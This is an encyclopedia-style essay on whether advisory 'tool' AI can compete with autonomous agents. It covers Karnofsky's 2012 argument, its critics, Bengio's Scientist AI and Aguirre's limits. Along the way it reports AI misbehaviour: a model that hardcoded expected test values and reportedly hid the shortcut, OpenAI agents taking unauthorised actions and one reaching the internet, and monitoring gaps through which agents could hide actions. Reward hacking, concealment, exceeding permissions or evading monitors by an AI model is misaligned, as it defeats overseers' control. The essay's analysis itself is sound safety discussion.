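# Tool AI and agent AI: whether specialised tools stay competitive with general agents

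## What separates a tool from an agent

A tool AI works out information or options, displays them, and leaves the action to a person. An agent AI chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out itself, usually over many steps. Writers on AI have argued since about 2012 over whether the most capable systems will be tools or agents. There is a parallel debate over whether many specialised systems can stay competitive with a few general ones.

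The vocabulary comes from a charity evaluation, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), published that May on the discussion site LessWrong, whose wiki credits him with the term "tool AI". Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then co-directed, would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of AI far beyond human ability. One of his objections was that the institute assumed advanced AI would act on its own, and he gave Google Maps as a counterexample. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. It does not drive the car, and the driver can follow the route, change the settings to see another, or ignore the advice.

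Karnofsky turned the example into a definition with two steps. In the first, both a tool and an agent calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. For a route planner, A is a route, P might be the time saved, and D is the map and traffic readings. In the second, a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions also score well, whereas an agent executes A. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can build either a tool or an agent. Karnofsky thought they could do this in nearly all existing software, so he regarded the tool as the natural default. IBM's question-answering system Watson acted as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its candidate answers with a score for each instead of giving one.

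An earlier version of the idea is more explicit about the machinery. In an exchange of emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed a hypothetical "Google Maps AGI", AGI being artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability across all fields. (Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supported the Singularity Institute.) Karnofsky wrote the system out as a few lines of code. The program takes each possible action a, predicts its outcome f(a, D) from the data, and scores that outcome with a function U that it has built from the user's request. It keeps the best:

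a* = argmax U(f(a, D)), taken over all possible actions a

In a tool, the last line of the code reports a* to the user. Almost all the difficulty is in building the prediction function f, which tools and agents both need. Tallinn concluded that anyone who has the predictor can turn the tool into an agent by adding a "main loop" that keeps consulting the predictor and acts on its answers. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably true, but added that a program that can only send packets of data over a network may be able to accomplish less than a well-funded person with a working body. How much the resulting agent can do therefore depends on what it is connected to.

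A route is easy to read off a map, but other results can be harder to display. Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, pointed out that the best plan for a large and vague aim would look more like a series of commands to type, laboratories to fund and emails to send, and nobody could judge such a plan from the raw list. The person would depend on a summary, and somebody would have to specify what makes a summary good. Armstrong thought this was nearly the whole problem. The definition still holds, since it still matters who takes the action, but it assumes a person who understands what is on the screen.

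### Who acts, and how wide is the competence

Whether a system acts is separate from how many fields it can work in, though the debate often merges the two. A specialist is a model or program built or trained for one task or field. A general model works across many fields without being rebuilt for each. Either can be a tool or an agent, which gives four combinations.

| | Specialist | General model |
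|---|---|---|
| **Tool: a person acts** | A route planner, which displays routes to a driver | A chatbot that only answers, on law one minute and cookery the next |
| **Agent: the system acts** | A trading algorithm, which buys and sells shares without asking a trader | A coding agent, which edits files and runs programs until the software works |

The coding agent belongs on the right, even though writing software is one field, because the model inside it is usually a general one. With different instructions and different software to use, that model could draft a contract. A general agent, in this sense, is an agent built on a general model, whatever job it is doing.

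Evidence about the rows of this table does not settle anything about the columns. If a trading firm stops asking its traders to confirm each order and makes more money, that is evidence for agents over tools in fast markets. It is not evidence about whether a general model would trade better than the firm's algorithm, which is still specialised. Conversely, a hospital might replace a program that reads only chest X-rays with a general model that reads any image, while the radiologist still makes every diagnosis. The new system would be more general but still a tool. A general agent can also act as orchestrator in a mixed system, handing parts of a job to specialists and combining what they return.

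From the start, the debate mixed the question of whether a system is a tool or an agent with the question of whether it is narrow or general. In May 2011 Tallinn argued to Karnofsky that the imagined Google Maps AGI was either a narrow system, safe only because it fell well short of human ability at something crucial such as programming, or a disguised oracle that seemed safe because they had considered only narrow uses of it. Karnofsky replied that he did not think of the system as necessarily narrow. But the programs he cited a year later to show that tools are normal (Google Search, Siri and the chess program Rybka) were all specialised. Their record is good evidence that narrow tools work, but weaker evidence that a general tool would, because none existed in 2012.

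### Oracles

The "oracle" in that exchange resembles a tool. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. An oracle and a tool may be impossible to tell apart from the outside, since both take questions and return answers. Karnofsky distinguished them by what drives the answer. The oracles he had read about were agents with goals. Their designers had either confined a potentially hostile system and let it communicate only through answers, or carefully given a system the goal of answering helpfully. His tool has no standing goal and only scores options and shows the scores.

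A tool and an agent would handle a very hard question differently. Tallinn proposed asking an oracle whether P equals NP, the open problem of whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly. A system whose goal is to answer questions has a reason to acquire more computing power or interfere with anything that prevents an answer, and Tallinn wanted its designers to explain what would prevent such side effects. Karnofsky's tool takes its data set as fixed. If more data would improve the result, it displays a recommendation to collect them, and a person decides whether to do so. Karnofsky allowed a short, predetermined list of harmless ways to look things up, such as Google queries, so a chatbot that searches the web before it replies can still count as a tool.

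Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 16*, part of a reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares two hypothetical programs that only produce text for a user who wants paperclips. One searches for the plan that would yield the most paperclips if the user carried it out. The other searches for the sentence that would yield the most paperclips once the user had read it. The first program may well rank highest a plan so unpleasant that the user refuses to carry it out, because its scoring ignores whether the user will agree. The second scores sentences by their effect on the user, so persuasion and deceit can raise a sentence's score.

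Usage varies. In Bostrom's scheme, as Grace (2014) summarises it in *Superintelligence 15*, an oracle can be either a tool without goals or an agent whose designers have restricted it to answering questions. It is clearer to reserve "oracle" for a system whose goal is to answer questions. Bostrom's scheme also has "genies", which carry out one command and then wait for the next, and "sovereigns", which pursue long-range objectives without waiting. Both are agents in the sense of the table. The name "sovereign" is slightly misleading, since Grace notes that an AI that did an ordinary office job on its own would be one.

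### Other meanings of "agent"

"Agent" causes more confusion than "tool". Willison (2024), in *Building effective agents*, complains that people who use the word seem to assume everyone shares their definition. It has at least three everyday senses besides the one in the table.

Some people use "agent" to mean a system that acts unprompted. A spreadsheet does nothing until somebody types into it, but a script that checks a company's servers every few minutes and sends an email when one fails needs no request. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* gave that script as an example of an existing agent, along with a robot that cleaned the commenter's living room. The script is an agent only in a loose sense, because it makes no choices and just sends an email when a server fails.

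In law and economics, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, as an estate agent does for a seller. Trading software is an agent in this sense for the firm that owns it. This definition covers whose interests the software is supposed to serve, but not how much freedom it has. The firm may want to limit that freedom, since a program with more freedom can lose more money.

In a third sense, an agent must have goals of its own. Bostrom leans towards this sense when he defines a tool as a system that its designers did not intend to show goal-directed behaviour. Grace treats goal-directedness and human oversight as separate scales. She imagines a program that runs unattended, continually reading scientific papers and writing accurate popular books, without trying to bring anything about. She calls it an "autonomous tool", and suspects that such programs are plausible only for a limited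 range of tasks.

Philosophers sometimes set a stricter standard for agency. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has called AI an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, replies that agency takes forethought, intention and the capacity to reflect on oneself, which machines currently lack, and that AI is therefore a tool. Much of this disagreement, both with Harari and with anyone who sells "AI agents", is about the word. Harari and Margaryan could watch a program delete a file and agree on everything that happened. The functional definition is enough for studying whether agents displace tools in practice, because it requires only that the system chose the action and carried it out, and leaves open whether it had intentions.

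Within that functional sense, engineers also distinguish agents from workflows. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in December 2024 that some of its customers used "agent" only for fully autonomous systems, while others applied it to programs that follow a set procedure. It proposed calling these programs workflows. In a workflow, programmers fix the sequence of steps in advance, such as translating the complaint, classifying it and drafting a reply, whereas in an agent the model decides what to do next and which software to use. A workflow that also sends the reply acts on the world, but people set its steps in advance, so it falls between the rows of the table.

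### How a language model becomes an agent

Most of today's general agents contain a language model, a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. To produce a reply, the model predicts a fragment, adds it to the text, and predicts again. Developers often train the model further. Fine-tuning uses data from one task or field, such as medical records, and can make a general model somewhat more specialised. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something, receives a score, and adjusts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Its own actions therefore produce the data it learns from.

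In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern bases the distinction entirely on training. Gwern defines tools as functions that turn data into an output, such as a program that labels photographs, and agents as systems that have learned by reinforcement. This used to match fairly well the division between systems that only answer and systems that act. With language models it no longer does, because developers also use reinforcement learning on chatbots that only answer, and a model that has learned purely from text can still direct a series of actions. Gwern concedes something close to this in a remark on how well GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could imitate agents although it was trained to predict text. Training affects how well a model works as an agent, but it doesn't determine whether the model is one.

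The software around the model determines whether a system is a tool or an agent. Suppose an invoicing program prints the wrong due date on any invoice issued on 31 January. An agent would repair the program as follows.

1. The surrounding software sends the model a text containing the goal (correct the due dates) and a list of permitted actions, such as opening a file, changing a file or running the program's tests.
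2. The model produces text that proposes one of these actions, say, opening the file that calculates dates.
3. The software recognises the proposal and executes it.
4. The software adds the result, in this case the contents of the file, to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model proposes another action in the light of the result, and the loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or the software reaches a limit on the number of steps.

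*Agentic Workflows* quotes Willison's one-line definition of an agent built on a large language model (LLM): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." "Tools" here means programs that the model can call on, such as a search engine or a file editor. This is close to the opposite of Karnofsky's usage, because the more of these tools a model has, the less it resembles a tool AI.

Tallinn's 2011 main loop, a fairly simple piece of ordinary code that is separate from the predictor and turns predictions into actions, describes this arrangement rather well. Karnofsky's formula fits less neatly, because his agent calculates once, on a fixed data set, and then executes. In the loop, the data set grows with every step, and much of what enters it results from the system's own earlier actions. If the first correction to the due dates breaks the February invoices, the failed test becomes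 part of the next input and the model can try something else. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* treats this adjustment to feedback and intermediate results as what distinguishes agents from workflows. A language model also doesn't normally list every possible action and score each against an explicit P; its goal is a sentence in its input. The two-step definition therefore works better as a test of where the output goes than as a description of what happens inside the system.

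By that test, the same model can be a tool or an agent, depending on how it is used. It is a tool when an accountant pastes the faulty file into a chat window, asks what is wrong, and gets a suggested correction that she can copy into the program or discard. If she instead uses the model through a coding program that shows each proposed action and makes the change only after she accepts it, the arrangement is human approval, which falls between the two. If she then tells the program to proceed without asking, she has an agent, even though the model has not been retrained. Its permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do. A bad correction in a copy of the invoicing program spoils only the copy, but an agent with access to the live billing system could send the wrong due date to every customer before she next looked at the screen.

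## The case for AI that only advises

Karnofsky argued in 2012 that people should expect AGI to be a tool by default, because nearly all existing software can run as a tool and usually does. A program that scores possible actions can stop after the scoring, he wrote, and one that only displays its scores has no motive to deceive whoever reads them. He concluded that a general system of this kind would be very useful and much safer than an agent.

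Karnofsky gave safety so much weight because he thought the alternative was too dangerous. The Singularity Institute hoped to design an agent with a "Friendly" goal, meaning one compatible with what humans want. Karnofsky put the probability of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent, even if the institute finished its design and a hundred outstanding experts approved it. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, but he reasoned that complicated plans usually fail without feedback and that nobody can hold a trial run of an all-powerful agent. A tool would allow some testing, because its users could study its predictions about an agent with a given goal before anyone built that agent.

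### What most software does

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied later in 2012 with counterexamples to the claim about ordinary software. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture and corrects a skid, factory robots move parts themselves, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People overlook this code because they see only the small part of a program that they interact with. Yudkowsky thought that when programmers did involve a person, it was usually because the machine could not yet do that part of the job. In some theorem-proving programs, for example, a human suggests how to approach a proof and the software carries it out.

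Karnofsky conflated the claim that software can work as a tool with the claim that it usually does. The first is true of nearly everything on Yudkowsky's list. An engineer could, for example, make a car's stability control display "brake the left rear wheel" and leave the braking to the driver, although the car would crash before the driver could read the message. Karnofsky's forecast about AGI relied on the second claim, which is true only of programs with a screen and a user in front of it.

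### Separating the choice from the action

In Karnofsky's sketch, the program scores every possible action. Yudkowsky objected that even a route planner doesn't check every route. It uses shortcuts to skip most of them, and the fastest methods return a route that is only close to the best.

Harder problems need more than shortcuts. Counting the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's Cube is easy, but researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They had to do original mathematics and invent new software before they had good solutions to compare. A machine that found better plans than people can, for every kind of problem, would have to do similar research itself.

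A developer can still remove the last step, the one that affects the outside world, because the software that executes a language model's proposals is separate from the model. But the calculation before the advice may be a large project in itself. A system that spends a week writing and running its own experiments before recommending anything may have taken thousands of steps that no person reviewed, and all of them would count as "calculating" in Karnofsky's scheme.

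Yudkowsky's broader complaint was that an English instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else is far from a design. The sketch assumed working parts that could understand what the user wants, predict consequences, find plans and explain them. Developers have since made more progress on the first than he seems to have expected. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a 2023 LessWrong discussion, one participant recalled an old example of a machine that floods the room when asked to fill a cauldron, and pointed out that ChatGPT handles most requests with reasonable common sense. Another credited its training on human writing, which taught it what people normally mean. Neither observation has much bearing on whether an AI can explain its plans.

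### Whether an adviser would mislead

Karnofsky argues that a program that calculates and then reports doesn't "want" anything. It may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but nobody has reason to expect it to deceive them deliberately.

Yudkowsky argued that people may be unable to check the report. If Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, recommends a pawn move and its operator asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence because it yields a protein that cures cancer, people cannot confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. After a few such answers, the designers will ask for plans that a person can understand, which brings back Armstrong's problem of specifying a good summary.

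The obvious rules for choosing explanations go wrong, even when nobody has programmed the system to deceive. Suppose the program prefers explanations that leave the reader with accurate beliefs. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program reports that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself in despair, which makes the report accurate and ends the disease at no cost. If the program instead prefers explanations that lead to good results, it can rank a useful falsehood above the truth, as in Grace's paperclip example.

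The claim about motives therefore holds for a program that prints its scores in a fixed format, as a route planner more or less does, but not for one that chooses its words by their effect on the reader. The claim also assumes that programmers write the instructions, whereas developers train language models and find out afterwards how they behave. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model sometimes passed software tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem, although its developers had tried to prevent this, and some users reported that it hid the shortcut. It was working as a coding agent, so the example is better evidence about trained systems in general than about tools.

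### A tool that recommends an agent

Armstrong added another argument in *Tools want to become agents*. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the energy, money and influence they have, that plan will use their resources as effectively as possible. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be far more capable than the rest. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to let the AI pursue it. This need not be obvious from the plan. It might involve copying the AI's software into an agent as one step among hundreds, or getting people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

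One commenter objected that a tool asked to plan for a million paperclips and then stop would have no reason to propose an agent that makes paperclips forever. Another replied that the instruction to stop applies to the tool, but its plan can still include an agent. Armstrong called the argument "somewhat weaker" than an earlier one of the same kind, and it depends on how well a toy example applies to real systems.

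Even so, it exposes a gap in Karnofsky's reasoning. An entirely honest tool could make the recommendation in plain words, and its user would be free to refuse. But where delegation is more efficient, good advice will include the fact that the user is slowing things down, and a user with competitors has a reason to act on that advice.

A tool could also become an agent gradually. A commenter on Armstrong's post asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more agent-like when each small addition looks like a good idea. For example, Karnofsky's answer to worries about data collection allowed developers to drop particular steps of human review once experience showed that the tool's requests for more data were sound. Dropping a step this way is sensible engineering, but doing it often enough turns the tool into an agent.

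Other critics had told Karnofsky that AGI would almost certainly come from a program that rewrites its own code, and that such a program must be an agent. He disagreed with both claims. Self-improving algorithms had not yet caused any explosion in ability, and he expected programs to become good enough at self-improvement only when strong AGI arrived or later. By then, people would already have a powerful tool. A self-improvement process could also stop after a set number of rounds or at a set level of intelligence, and produce a new tool. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a commenter described a cautious version of this process, in which the program shows people its proposed code changes and they decide whether to install them.

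Nothing since then has shown that this arrangement is impossible, but developers have also built agents. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, two OpenAI researchers boasted in July 2025 that they had used their latest agent to train a better version of itself.

### How the forecast fared

Yudkowsky also denied that tool AI was the obvious default. AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not seen it as the obvious answer, and the leading textbook discussed the dangers of AI for three and a half pages without proposing it. This defends the institute against a charge of negligence, but it is poor evidence about what engineers would build.

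AI companies first built general tools, the chatbots that appeared from late 2022, and then built agents. A participant in the 2023 discussion credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing the chatbots, but judged that the opposite forecast was proving right, because companies were turning the same models into agents as fast as they could. They had commercial reasons to do this, since customers wanted agents and investors were excited about them. In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year.

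Karnofsky had anticipated that people might choose agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that a programmer who did this would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of greed, and would hardly slow down to install a carefully designed Friendly goal. He concluded that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This was a fair reply to the institute, but it undermined his forecast that AI would be built as tools by default, because we shouldn't expect that if people race to build agents.

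By 2025, the claims about what is possible had held up better than the prediction that tools would prevail. Developers can build a general tool and leave out the step that acts. But they can no longer assume that the tool has no motive to deceive, and the safety of the arrangement depends on its having none. More recent advocates of advisory AI don't predict that tools will prevail. They accept that agents may be more useful and ask for limits on them.

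### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, leads one such project. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only state probabilities.

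It has two components. A world model generates theories that would explain the available data and gives each a weight according to how well it does so. An inference machine then answers a question by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, T) × P(T | data), summed over all theories T

Suppose patients improve after taking a new drug. One theory, with a weight of 0.7, is that the drug works. The other, with a weight of 0.3, is that most of them would have recovered anyway. If the next patient has a 0.9 chance of recovery under the first theory and 0.5 under the second, the system's estimate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Using both theories instead of settling on the likelier one keeps the system from giving an answer with more confidence than the data allow. Given the data and the starting assumptions, there is one correct number, so an ideal system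 can't choose an answer for its effect on the listener. A real neural network would only approximate that number, and Bengio and his co-authors expect the approximation to improve with more computing power.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes to train such an AI without two influences that shape chatbots. A chatbot may pick up human motives along with human knowledge from the text it learns to continue. Developers then usually train it towards answers that people rate highly, which rewards whatever pleases the raters.

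Before training, software would separate claims that somebody made from facts that are known to be true. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that calls its product safe. The training data would record that the company said this on a certain date, and the predictor would use all the evidence to estimate the probability that the product is safe. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of executed programs would enter the data as facts.

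The training would be "consequence-invariant", which means that no reward depends on what happened after somebody used a prediction. If a system predicted a run on a bank and thereby started one, rewarding it for accuracy after the event would reward it for causing the panic. A consequence-invariant system learns only from a fixed set of past data, so the panic cannot reinforce the behaviour that caused it. Developers could include the episode in the data for a later training run, but only as another event to explain. Karnofsky had thought that tools lack a motive to deceive because of how programmers write software. Under this proposal, developers must deliberately ensure that property during training.

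Bengio and his co-authors say such a predictor could speed up scientific research, help design more intelligent systems safely, and act as a guardrail for agents. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate the probability of specified harms. Ordinary code would then block the installation if the estimate exceeded a limit that people had chosen. The predictor would have to be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent might find ways around it. Developers could quickly build a first version of the guardrail by fine-tuning an existing model, but in the full design they would train a new one from scratch.

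The main result from 2026 is a theorem about the risk that this training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. In simplified notation:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

All the predictors that training could produce can be sorted into groups with similar training scores. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

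These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a predictor could cause a serious disaster only by understating the danger consistently across many questions, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. They expect C to be modest because training doesn't reward the predictor for the consequences of its predictions. Both are plausible, but the theorem is reassuring only to the extent that they hold.

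The design is also unfinished. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the software that sorts statements but does not give a completed method. Its guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that somebody builds around the predictor. The last omission is large because, as Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025, a user could keep asking the predictor what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carry out each answer and feed back the results. This is essentially the main loop that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) also notes that designs that aim at safety from the outset usually differ greatly from the standard method for training leading models. A company that fully adopted Scientist AI would therefore be trying an unproven method while its rivals kept improving the standard one.

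### Aguirre's limits

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, would restrict AI systems that combine certain abilities, however they are trained. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his AI policy essay *Keep The Future Human*, classifies systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence.

| Combination | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, but neither general nor highly capable | A program that bids in auctions | Allow |
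| General, but neither autonomous nor highly capable | A small language model | Allow |
| Highly capable, but narrow and easy to control | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Allow |
| Any two of the three | A highly capable general system that only answers questions | Allow, with major efforts to manage the risk |
| All three | A general agent at or above the level of human experts | Do not build |

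Aguirre calls everything above the last row "Tool AI". He uses the term more broadly than Karnofsky did, since it covers the bidding program, which is an agent because it acts without asking anyone. Aguirre counts it as a tool because people can control it. His proposal permits many specialised agents, as well as combinations of specialised parts that are together both general and highly capable, so long as people can follow how the parts work together.

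Control in this scheme means that people must make the important decisions themselves. When a system acts alone, its makers must state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that figure, as engineers do for other safety-critical machines. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs will eventually provide the justification, for instance by showing that an off switch always works. Such proofs are now feasible only for short programs and simple properties, so a strict rule would exclude most of today's general agents for some time.

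He acknowledges that cures for diseases would arrive later. But he thinks humanity would lose surprisingly little, because researchers with powerful tools could do much of the work, and people could still build more autonomous systems later if they learn to make them safe. This argument is persuasive only if everyone waits, because a company that waits alone loses customers now, and a competitor may build the more autonomous system anyway.

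### Restraint under competition

Bengio and colleagues write that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems, and they cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars. They see global coordination as the only solution, and hope that a safe alternative with many of the same benefits would make agreement easier.

In 2012, commenters discussing Karnofsky's post already disagreed about whether such restraint is possible. One compared it to asking scientists, before the atomic bomb was built, to work on something less destructive. Another replied that, as far as anyone knows, no country has built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radiation. The same commenter conceded that building a bomb takes huge facilities and political will, while building an agent might take only knowledge and sufficiently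 powerful computers.

OpenAI provided a small test in 2026. Over the summer its agents took a number of unauthorised actions, and the company has since informed more than 100 organisations about incidents of this kind. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was slowing down. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the new precautions brought significant costs and delays to research, and that monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covered. The headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI with its competitor Meta.

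OpenAI imposed a stricter pause in September, after a model in training reached the internet even though the company had meant to keep it offline. OpenAI stopped that training run and then suspended "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Inference means running a model that developers have already trained, and tool-use means letting it operate other software. The restriction on inference came close to Karnofsky's line between tools and agents, because it seems not to have covered a model that only wrote answers for a person to read.

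OpenAI resumed frontier model training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it used agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses they found and tightened its network controls. It abandoned further training of the model that had reached the internet.

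OpenAI, a leading developer, was willing to stop work on its best agents for 11 days while its competitors carried on, to its own disadvantage. This counts against the view that competition makes any restraint impossible. But the pause was short, and OpenAI planned to resume work on agents once it had repaired its safeguards. Bengio's and Aguirre's proposals would require companies to forgo the most capable general agents for years, even when nothing had recently gone wrong.

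A longer pause would also depend on competitors being able to see who was complying. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training about three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the organisations it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that neither organisation had verified the fixes.

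## The case that agents displace tools

Any plan to limit AI to giving advice requires companies to give up whatever agents do better than tools. Gwern thinks they would give up a lot, for two reasons. Agents are worth more to buyers because they deliver results instead of advice. They also become more intelligent, because a system that acts can choose what it learns from. If only the first reason holds, a country that keeps to tools becomes poorer and slower but still gets the best available advice. If the second also holds, its advice is worse too. Gwern's essay was online by August 2017, about five years before ChatGPT, so there is now a fair amount of evidence on both reasons.

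### Results instead of advice

Gwern argues that advice is only a substitute for the outcome people want, and that buyers will prefer the outcome itself once somebody sells it. People who ask Google Maps for a route want to reach their destination, and many would be happy not to drive at all. An investor has little use for advice on which share to buy in the next few microseconds, because the chance is gone before she can read it. Armed forces face similar pressure to adopt agents. Gwern reports that the US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, that the oversight showed signs of turning into rubber-stamping, and that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people would audit only afterwards.

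YouTube is his main commercial example. Its recommendation software originally predicted which video a viewer would watch next. Engineers then retrained it with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that also accounts for what happens after a recommendation. The work's lead author called this YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said "we can really lead the users toward a different state". This is good evidence for reinforcement learning but weaker evidence that agents displace tools, because both versions recommended videos and left the viewer to choose one.

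Gwern even doubts that Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, is really one, and calls it a "secret agent". Google presumably tests variations on its users constantly to see which ones increase use, and drivers who follow the directions change the traffic that the program then measures. Google Maps is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition, since the driver turns the wheel, but a company can use a tool to pursue aims that its users don't share.

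Critics of the essay point out that most software is still passive, and that spreadsheets and word processors that act unprompted have not replaced the ordinary kind. But agents can use passive software too. A coding agent runs the same test programs as a human programmer, and those programs don't need to become agents. An agent displaces the person operating the tools, so a world with many more agents could also contain more passive software.

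### How much a human step costs

A step that waits for a person limits the speed of the whole job. Gwern uses Amdahl's law to show how much. Take a job that lasts one unit of time, and let p be the share of it that a machine can speed up. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. If the machine does its part s times faster, that part takes p/s, and the whole job takes (1 − p) + p/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives:

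speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), however good the machine is.

Suppose a clerk takes 50 minutes to assess an insurance claim and a manager takes 10 minutes to approve the result. The company replaces the clerk with a machine that works 10 times faster. Here p is 50/60 and s is 10, so the speed-up is 1/(1/6 + 1/12) = 4, and a claim takes 15 minutes instead of an hour. If the company also drops the approval, a claim takes 5 minutes, 12 times faster than before. If it keeps the approval, even an instantaneous machine could make the process at most 6 times faster, because the manager would still take 10 minutes.

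| Speed of the machine | Time with approval | Time without approval | Gain from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the clerk | 60 minutes | 50 minutes | 1.2-fold |
| 10 times faster | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 3-fold |
| 100 times faster | 10.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 21-fold |

The manager adds 10 minutes in every row, but that delay matters far more when the machine is fast. Gwern therefore expects the pressure to remove people to grow as AI improves, until a company might accept a machine that is worse than a person in most respects but much quicker or cheaper. In high-frequency trading, if a person accounts for half the delay in a decision, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. He thinks no profitable firm could accept that. Removing people carries a risk, because when a program goes wrong, as one did at the trading firm Knight Capital,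 people may not understand the fault in time to stop the losses.

The law measures how long one job takes from start to finish, which isn't always what a company cares about. An insurer with a thousand claims can have the manager approve one while the machine assesses the next, and it can hire more managers. Each approval then costs 10 minutes of a manager's wages, which is too much for a claim on a lost umbrella but trivial for one on a burnt-down factory. The manager could also review only the unusual claims. The delay is hardest to avoid when each step depends on the one before. If an agent repairs a program in 200 successive steps and a person spends a minute approving each, the approvals alone take more than three hours.

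The law also accounts for the manager's time but not for the mistakes she catches. Gwern expects people to catch fewer mistakes as machines improve and human skills fade. He cites advanced chess, where humans who played with the help of chess programs eventually became a source of errors.

His conclusion is more cautious than the essay's title. He writes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and fear of failures that hit many machines at once could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but that the pressure to adopt them will remain. This makes the prediction hard to refute, because a market that keeps using tools for decades may still switch to agents later.

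### Learning by choosing

The argument about learning is less familiar. Gwern counts any choice a system makes for itself as an action, even if it only affects things inside the computer, and sorts these actions by level.

| Level | What the system chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within one calculation | Which parts of the input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, what to retrieve from memory | A translation model that looks again at an earlier word in the sentence |
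| Within training | Which examples to study and how much to adjust after each | An image classifier that spends more time on the pictures it gets wrong |
| In collecting data | Which new examples to request | A classifier that asks a person to label the photograph it is least sure about |
| In designing the network | Its size, its structure and the settings used in training | A program that tries many small networks and keeps the best design |
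| In an environment | Which moves or experiments to try | AlphaGo playing Go against itself |

He argues that at every level, a system that chooses well gets better results than one that follows a fixed procedure, because a system learns very little from most data. For example, a network that already recognises dogs gains almost nothing from another dog photograph.

Active learning, in which the learner picks the examples it wants labelled, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an engineer wants to find, to within 1 kilogram, the load at which a type of bolt breaks. She knows that it lies between 0 and 1,000 kilograms, and each test shows only whether the bolt broke. If she picks n loads at random, neighbouring loads will be about 1,000/n kilograms apart on average, so she needs on the order of 1,000 tests.

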